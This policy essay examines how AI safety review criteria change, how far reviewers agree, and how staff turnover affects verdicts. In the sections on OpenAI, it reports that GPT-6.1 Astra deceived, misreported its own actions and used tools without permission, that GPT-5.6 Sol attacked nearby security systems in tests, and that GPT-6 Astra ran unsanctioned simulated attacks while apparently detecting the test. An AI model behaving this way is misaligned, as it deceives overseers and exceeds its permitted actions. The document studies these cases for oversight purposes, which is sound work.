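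The change of leadership seems the more likely explanation for the FDA's reversal, though the agency seldom comments on individual products and may have had reasons it did not publish. BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA reverses course* lists several other companies that reached agreement with the agency soon after Makary left. The FDA knew in June that the four-year results were due by the end of September. Waiting for them would have given it new evidence to cite, whichever way it decided, and patients would probably have lost only a few weeks, because uniQure did not apply until September.

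### Whether loosening should need more proof than tightening

A false pass usually does more harm than a needless delay, and this is the main argument for demanding more proof before loosening a criterion. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the harm from holding back a safe one. If p is the probability that the looser criterion is safe, the reviewers should choose it only when

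p × D > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + D).

If H is nine times D, they need to be more than 90% sure that the looser criterion is safe. By the same reasoning, they should tighten a criterion if they see more than a 10% chance that it is too lax.

This formula favors the stricter version, whichever came first, and how strongly depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from a wrong approval. For a fatal disease with no treatment, a year's delay might do about as much harm as approving a useless operation, so 50% would be enough. A lower bar might also be right for a model that helps hospitals defend their computers than for one that mostly writes advertisements, if the two are equally dangerous.

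The second argument is that developers write their own criteria and lose money while a model waits, so loosening a criterion during a review deserves more suspicion. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes an example at xAI. In August 2025 xAI committed in a published framework not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If so, it could have written that exemption into the framework the week before.

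However, a rule that made it easy to tighten criteria and very hard to loosen them would keep overly strict criteria in place, and these mistakes would accumulate. Government reviewers can also have the opposite bias from developers, toward strictness, because the public blames officials for disasters much more often than for delays.

Making it hard to loosen a criterion can also distort the findings. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Anthropic dropped the binding commitments in 2026. But staff who can't openly change a criterion may be tempted to interpret the test results leniently instead, and outsiders would find that much harder to detect.

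The best compromise is probably to require the same six steps for tightening or loosening a criterion, but with different default timing. A tightening could take effect immediately and lapse after 30 days unless the outside approver confirmed it. Reviewers could then respond to an emergency, but an official could not use a temporary measure to hold back a company indefinitely. A loosening would take effect only after approval.

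OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 is a good example of justified tightening. The company strengthened its alignment thresholds and the security requirements for its training environments, and on August 28 it restarted the large training run it had paused. It also based a test on the incident, to see whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Outsiders could see what had prompted the change and how it had affected the company's plans, though OpenAI both proposed and approved the new criteria.

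### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as its first model under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Part of that standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy without Anthropic's safeguards. Eight days before the release, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights.

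Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that stolen weights add little to the danger of amateurs getting help with weapons, and that the dangers of automated AI research at this level do not depend on theft. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic also said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and was applying the standard as a precaution. It described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorize access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. The company promised to keep improving its defenses against insiders.

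Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If it covered most of the technical staff, the change was large, particularly since criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. They also thought that a stolen model could spread widely even if the thief had no interest in weapons. Their most serious concern was that, given the timing, Anthropic might have narrowed the standard because it could not meet the old one, although no public evidence shows this.

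Anthropic's argument about theft may well be right. It is very hard to stop a determined insider who needs the weights to do their job, and a standard that nobody can meet doesn't improve security. But Anthropic offered a new argument rather than new evidence, and it could have made that argument months earlier, when no launch depended on it. It is also unclear how voluntary the precaution was, because Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that the company had not determined to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold.

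Anthropic did better on notice and records than many companies would have. It posted the new policy online with a marked-up comparison to the old one, which let critics spot the change within days. However, it did not draw attention to the narrowing when it announced the protections. It could have removed most of the suspicion by adding a sentence on whether its security had met the old requirement the day before the change. If its security had met the requirement, the timing would hardly have mattered. Otherwise, Anthropic could have admitted this and explained how it would protect the model in the meantime.

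### OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. People disputed what the framework required, although nobody had changed its text.

According to Gallagher, a High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In the introduction to its safety report for the model, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. But on page 29 it acknowledged that these measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

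OpenAI said in its defense that the framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI was right about the ambiguity, it had written the framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have prevented the problem. The same principle would suit safety frameworks. When a developer finds during a review that a criterion has two plausible readings, it should apply the stricter one to the current model and then clarify the text. If the stricter reading is unworkable, the developer should openly propose loosening the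 criterion and have someone else approve the change.

The defense is weaker on autonomy, because a developer cannot rule out an ability it cannot measure. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy in February as it was about Astra's hacking ability in August, it would have applied the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release. California fines companies at most $1 million per violation for breaking a framework, which is a tiny amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

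### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both inside the company and after release.

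The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each problem.

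OpenAI probably did not have to change a criterion to reach this decision. When it launched the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it internally. It had also raised its alignment thresholds in August. The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and went against its commercial interest, so there is less reason to suspect that anyone adjusted the standard to justify it.

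Outsiders can't confirm this, because in the reported interviews Jain described the model's behavior without giving a pass mark. If the criterion was only to do no worse than GPT-6 Astra, whether it was strict enough depends largely on how safe that model was. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. But on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, a model that only matched GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests might not be safe enough.

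In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor under the same pressure might have released the model anyway. This is a strong argument for an outside approver, even when the developer decides correctly.

OpenAI planned to keep using the same underlying model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, less than two months later. A pass so soon could mean that OpenAI had fixed the problems or that it had relaxed the criterion. OpenAI could show which most clearly by publishing the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same two evaluations, along with the pass marks and the dates it set them.

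## Measuring how far reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers can apply the same wording to the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, as Kestrel's two graders did when they marked the same recordings. A model can therefore fail one review and pass another even if nobody changed the criteria. To tell whether such a reversal is suspicious, an outsider needs to know how often reviewers disagree when the criteria and evidence stay the same. Machine learning conferences and research funders have measured this by giving the same work to separate groups of reviewers.

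### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. Several reviewers score each paper, and a more senior reviewer, the area chair, recommends a decision. In 2014 the organizers randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (25.9%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, this estimate is imprecise, and the true share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to just over 60%.

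*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 organizers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each chosen paper and split them at random into two committees, without telling them that the paper had a duplicate. The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time.

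The experiment probably understates disagreement in one way. It counts 118 of the 882 papers as agreement because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. However, some authors replied only to the committee that seemed more favorable, which may have increased disagreement.

Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down a level, and counting those close calls as agreement lowers the split rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. However, on 24 papers each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

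Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts these two experiments as the only direct measurements of how a conference's decisions would change with different reviewers. More recent work relies on statistical models. Huang uses public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The method somewhat underestimates disagreement. When Huang tested it on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

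Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, model the scores that reviewers gave before discussion. They estimate that a rerun of the review would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% for the 2027 conference. Most of the drop in the final year came from ICLR collecting fewer reviews per paper and replacing a six-level scale with a four-level one. In their simulation, 21% of papers then tied exactly at the cutoff. Verdicts can therefore become less predictable even if reviewers are as careful as before.

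### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because reviewers who approve most cases will often agree by chance. For example, if two reviewers each approve 90 of the same 100 cases at random, they will agree on 82 of them on average.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First reviewer refuses | 10 | 15 | 25 |
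| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 cases, so raw agreement is 75%. If they had instead decided at random, with the same approval rates, they would both have approved 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and both refused 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

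A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The NeurIPS results give a kappa of about 0.33 for 2014 and just under 0.35 for 2021, slightly lower than the reviewers' kappa in this example.

The table also shows that a single reversal is weak evidence that the criteria have changed. The second reviewer refused 15 of the 75 cases that the first approved. If the two disagreed as often when reviewing AI models, and the second replaced the first, one in five approved models would fail a second review under the same criteria.

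Kappa is most useful when one verdict is rare. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but both flagged only 3 of the same papers. Neither committee flagged the other 840, so raw agreement was almost 96%, but kappa was only 0.11. Safety reviewers also look for rare problems, so a developer could truthfully report 96% agreement even if its reviewers almost never identified the same danger.

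### When grant reviewers did not agree at all

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks scientists to score applications for research grants. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers had the same instructions, but their scores showed no agreement about which applications were better. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Each reviewer was nevertheless consistent from one application to the next, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*.

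This result is easy to overstate, because the NIH had already funded all 25 applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that these applications came from roughly the top 18% of submissions, where there is little difference in quality for reviewers to agree about. Pier and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, at 0, with a 95% interval up to 0.14. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 in two sets of applications, one of them from the NIH, that covered the full range of quality.

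A large study from September 2026 is less encouraging, although it too covers strong and weak applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews of the same application raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, still below 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. If r is the reliability of one review, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

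kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Based on these funders' figures, reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Few AI developers could find that many qualified people for each criterion, so they would do better to make each judgment easier to repeat.

One of the four funders, the Foundation Dam, had the smallest average gap between reviewers' scores and also the lowest reliability. Its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, so they seldom disagreed by much but also rarely distinguished one application from another. Similar scoring may also help explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European research proposals, which its authors partly attribute to the high quality of the submissions. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should therefore give the full table of verdicts and explain how they chose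 the cases.

### Noise, missed flaws and differences of opinion

After the 2021 experiment, the organizers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair still agreed with their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

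More worryingly, some splits arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Reviewers should not average out these splits as noise, because the committee that found the error had better evidence, even if more reviewers had approved the paper.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marked, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They do not think conferences should try to eliminate this disagreement. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, even though they would be choosing badly. Specialists also notice different things. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than the average, although Hesselberg and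 colleagues had expected them to disagree less. Beygelzimer and colleagues see some disagreement as unavoidable, and warn that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that each committee chose for special presentation, the two lists would have had 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common.

Discussion can hide disagreement without resolving it. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement in four mock NIH panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for numerical scores and more than two reviewers. Before the reviewers talked, alpha was 0.08. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Each panel had settled on its own understanding of the scale. A developer that looked only at one panel's final scores would have concluded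 that the reviewers agreed fairly well.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated what happens if ICLR reviewers adjust their scores after discussion without learning anything new about the papers. With the 2025 scores, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. This shows that agreement after a meeting is poor evidence of accuracy. It doesn't show that reviewers should stop discussing papers, because real discussions can correct mistakes and the simulation leaves that out.

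Agreement among AI reviewers can also be misleading. In a test modeled on the NeurIPS experiments, *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models agreed with each other more than human committees had, especially when the models came from the same family. Two related models may agree because they miss the same problems. A developer that replaces human graders with AI ones could therefore raise its kappa while making more mistakes.

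### What training and structured forms can do

The evidence that training reviewers reduces disagreement is weak. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, which found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers and no clear evidence of an effective method. The reason may be that, in their own data, most disagreement depended on which reviewer assessed which application. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and removing every reviewer's general tendency to be strict or lenient would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%.

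A trial at ICML, a third machine learning conference, had better results on a different measure, review quality. The organizers selected promising new reviewers and mentored them. According to AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020), 30% of the new reviewers' reviews exceeded the area chairs' expectations, compared with 14% in the main pool. Because the trial combined selection with mentoring, it can't show which one helped, and reviewers who write better reviews do not necessarily agree more.

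Tests of reviewers can also easily measure the wrong skill. *Grant Peer Review*, a study of training, checked whether participants understood the NIH scale by asking them to score four descriptions taken directly from the scoring instructions, such as a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses. Someone could pass that test and still disagree with a colleague about whether a real weakness was minor.

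The case for structured scoring, in which reviewers answer separate questions before giving an overall verdict, is stronger in theory than in published results. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring qualities such as rigor and originality separately and agreeing beforehand on how to combine them. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers independently rated the strength of published studies in this way. Alpha was only 0.16 for the overall rating. Separate questions helped where they were concrete. Alpha reached 0.59 on whether a study had presented its data properly in graphs, but was 0.15 on whether it had dealt with other changes happening at the same time.

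However, Erosheva and colleagues note earlier research in which grant reviewers agreed no better, and sometimes worse, on separate criteria than on overall scores. Separate scores can also share a bias. In an experiment presented at the Peer Review Congress, people rated the quality of reviews on several criteria, and a review's length biased their scores on every one.

Hesselberg and colleagues still expect clearer criteria, worked examples and structured forms to help more than training alone, though only gradually. That seems right for AI reviews. Asking reviewers whether any tester got past the filter within 40 hours, and whether the developer fixed the method they used, would be more useful than asking "Are the safeguards adequate?" five times in slightly different words, which will achieve little.

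### Where the comparison with AI reviews fails

Little evidence exists on how far AI safety reviewers agree, and the public cases are hard to interpret. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute described GPT-6 Astra's alignment differently, but both could be correct because they ran different tests. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to measuring agreement, since all 16 employees judged the same model, and they were unanimous. But agreement among colleagues about one model can't show how often independent reviewers would disagree about others.

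The results from conferences and funders are therefore a useful warning that safety reviewers may disagree, but they don't show how often. Conferences have to rank papers because places are limited, while any number of models can pass a safety threshold, which should make safety reviews more consistent. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a survey of 52 experiments, suggests that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of funding decisions for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top ones.

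Safety reviewers can also rely on measurements. Once Kestrel's developer has fixed the decision rule, any two people who look at an interval from −4.1 to 12.1 points will agree that it is below 15. They are more likely to disagree about whether the laboratory procedure was realistic or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and those questions resemble judgments about the quality of a paper. Reviewers will also split more often over models close to a threshold than over models far below it.

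Conferences reject most papers, and acceptances, the rarer verdict, were less stable. If safety reviewers approve most models, their refusals may be less stable than their approvals, as the NeurIPS ethics flags suggest. An outsider who wants to know whether reviewers reliably catch dangerous models should therefore ask how often a second reviewer would approve a model that the first refused.

Mistakes also have different consequences in safety reviews than in grant or paper reviews. Pier's team recommended eliminating the weaker grant proposals and then choosing among the rest by lottery, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. A lottery may be a fair way to divide a limited budget, but nobody should use one to decide whether a model is dangerous. Cortes and Lawrence see some benefit in inconsistent errors, because a good but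 unusual paper can still be accepted elsewhere. In a safety review, the same inconsistency would reward a developer for resubmitting a dangerous model until a lenient reviewer approved it.

### Measuring agreement on Kestrel

Kestrel's developer could start by giving two reviewers the same evidence file and asking each to record a verdict on every criterion, with reasons, before they talk. They can then discuss the case and change their minds, but the developer should keep the original answers. Otherwise it could not tell whether the reviewers agreed from the start or one persuaded the other.

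The 2021 NeurIPS experiment added about 10% to the conference's workload by having a tenth of its papers reviewed twice. A developer that releases four models a year would need 25 years to collect 100 models reviewed twice, even if it did this for every model. It could instead count each criterion as a separate case. With ten criteria per model, it would have 40 verdicts a year, few enough to get a second verdict on each.

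Even 40 is a small sample. If the reviewers had the same agreement rates as in the example, the approximate standard error of kappa would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.17,

so the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.71. Verdicts on the same model are also related, which makes the true uncertainty larger. A government institute could get a better estimate by pooling results from several developers.

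For some criteria, a second team should rerun the tests as well as judge the results. The developer should record those cases separately, because sampling error can make two runs differ even if the reviewers would interpret any given result the same way.

Reviewers should also judge some old cases again without knowing the original verdict. Peters and Ceci tried this with psychology journals in 1982, as *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts. They resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, under made-up, less prestigious affiliations. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Reviewers rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review again, mostly for serious flaws in their methods. The new affiliations may have caused some of the rejections, and selective journals reject most submissions anyway, so the result does not show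 that standards had risen.

Kestrel's developer could avoid the first problem by removing only the names, dates and verdicts from old evidence files and mixing the files with current cases. Reviewers would judge the old files by the criteria that applied at the time. AI reviewers may recognize a famous model from its scores, so they should say when they think they have. Suppose the developer includes ten files that earlier reviewers approved. If reviewers normally refuse one in five such files on a second review, the developer should expect about two refusals. Five or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, and would be a good reason to check whether reviewers had started to interpret the criteria more strictly.

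The developer also needs a rule for cases where reviewers disagree. The table compares four such rules, assuming that each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 4% | 19% |
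| A third reviewer settles splits | 10% | 3% |
| One approval out of two is enough | 36% | 1% |

Reviewers who read the same evidence file will probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion helps less than the table suggests. Requiring both reviewers to approve is still the best default when a false pass could cause serious harm. Adding a third reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes but lets through more than twice as many unsafe models. That may be acceptable when the danger is less serious.

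Before applying the rule, the two reviewers should compare reasons, in case one has found something the other missed. When the PEACHPIE reviewers discussed their ratings, the agreed rating matched the lowest of the three original ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one level higher in the other six. Their report takes this as a sign that discussion uncovers problems, although cautious reviewers may also simply defer to the harshest colleague. If a Kestrel reviewer withdraws a refusal, the record should therefore state which fact or argument answered the original concern.

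NeurIPS used the opposite default in 2021, accepting a paper if either committee approved it and nobody found a fatal flaw. In two cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal and had to work out conditions for acceptance together. Before the review starts, Kestrel's developer should name someone with no stake in the launch to settle such disputes.

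## Keeping judgments consistent when reviewers leave

A second opinion on a past review is most useful while the first reviewer can still explain the verdict. After that reviewer leaves, a successor can see that Kestrel passed, but may not know why an awkward result didn't count against it or which objections colleagues already answered. The successor then has to trust the old judgment or make a new one.

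How much knowledge is lost depends on how the reviewer leaves. People who resign usually give a few weeks' notice, which is long enough to explain open cases. They may also be leaving because of something they found, so the developer should ask them to put any safety concerns in writing. Planned rotation, in which reviewers serve fixed terms, is easier to manage because the replacement can start before the predecessor leaves. When superiors remove a reviewer, there is often no handover, and remaining colleagues may conclude that certain verdicts are unwelcome. Incompetence or a hidden conflict of interest can justify a removal, but if whoever ordered it has a stake in a pending decision, outsiders have good reason to distrust the successor's decisions.

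### Three heads of the US testing center

One departure from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, is hard to classify. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but he left within days. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official said the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarizes a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. A past job at a company under review is a conflict of interest, but Burns could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic's models.

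Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. On July 20, about three months after he started, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning. It gave no reason, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In August the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both men, although earlier in the same letter he described Fall as having resigned. Burns appears to have been removed. Fall may have resigned, been removed, or reached the end of a temporary appointment.

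Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had taken charge of the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only three weeks earlier, and he kept that job as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On November 8 there still wasn't one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

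### What changed at the center and what people fear

The clearest change is in what the center publishes. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the president's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

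That description is too broad. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and posted its findings. Later that month, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. NIST also lists recent guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Both assessments cover Chinese models, so the pause may apply only to American ones, though press accounts of it do not mention such a limit.

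The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Khanna cited press reports that the center's latest evaluations no longer include findings on content manipulation, such as whether a model repeats Chinese government propaganda. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed the center to research this and publish the results as appropriate. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists "malign foreign influence" among the subjects the center evaluates. If the reports are right, the testers have either dropped these tests or kept the results private. A new director who read only the official mission would not know that the practice had changed.

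The center's reporting lines may have changed too. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

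No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, or that a change of director has changed a test, a threshold or a verdict. This is only mildly reassuring, because the pause removed the reports in which such a change would be easiest to spot. Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House in June to let the center publish as much as possible, mainly because open findings help other researchers. Published findings would also let outsiders compare the center's judgments under one director with those under the next.

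The testing seems to have continued. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the center who said it was still testing advanced models as it always had. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared within about a week of Fall's resignation. The technical staff have probably provided more continuity than the directors, although the center has lost some of them too.

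Even a stable staff would not have made the government's decisions consistent. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 days before the government imposed export controls on them. According to Transformer, CAISI's findings had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and others with access to the president. Anyone judging whether new reviewers have changed a verdict should therefore first check whether the reviewers made the decision.

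### Turnover at the developers and in Britain

Safety jobs at the developers also change hands often. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, started in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, who moved to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then led the work until he moved to recruiting in 2025. At the end of that year the company advertised for a new head, and early in 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

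These look like ordinary moves, but Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 was openly a protest. He wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever had led a team studying how to control future AI systems. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Outsiders learned more from Leike's statement than from most departures, but it concerned the company's priorities and did not help anyone interpret a particular threshold.

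In October 2024, Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. Anthropic relaxed its testing rules the same month. There is no sign that Kaplan caused the change, and the company gave other reasons for it. Still, when the rules and the person applying them change together, outsiders cannot tell how much each affected later verdicts. A developer could avoid this by having the outgoing officer apply the new rules to one past model.

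Britain's institute has also had temporary leadership. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. But the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and, by Transformer's count, almost six times its funding. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, probably because Transformer counts a government loan to CAISI. The institute's work does not seem to have suffered. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the institute's testers and none from CAISI.

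### What turnover does to decisions

The FDA has lost staff on a much larger scale. In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. The department promised to spare the scientists who review drugs and devices, but those reviewers relied on many of the people who left. At least five people ran the FDA's main drug center that year. One of them, Richard Pazdur, had been at the agency for 26 years and announced his retirement three weeks after taking the job. Prasad and Commissioner Makary left in 2026.

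Delays are the easiest effect to see. In June 2025 the FDA told KalVista, a company awaiting a decision on a drug for a hereditary swelling disorder, that it would miss its deadline because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The agency approved the drug a few weeks later. Changes in how the agency interprets its criteria are much harder to trace to staffing. The best candidate is its two reversals on uniQure's gene therapy, but we can't tell from one case with disputed facts how often this happens.

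Patent offices provide better evidence, because thousands of examiners apply the same legal criteria to similar applications. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) found that more experienced American examiners cited less prior work and were more likely to grant a patent. If AI safety reviewers behave the same way, replacing a veteran with a novice would make verdicts stricter even if the criteria stayed the same.

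Experience may not be the cause, though. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application as it promotes them. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) found that examiners granted more patents after they got less time per application. A developer should check whether the workload changed before blaming a new reviewer for a change in verdicts.

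An earlier article by Frakes and Wasserman, *Patent Office Cohorts* (2016), found that patent examiners' grant rates depended partly on the year they were hired, and that these differences lasted throughout their careers. This is more worrying for anyone who has to replace several reviewers at once, because newcomers seem to learn what a criterion means from the practice around them when they start. A developer that hires a whole new team during a rushed launch could be stuck with that team's interpretation of the criteria for years.

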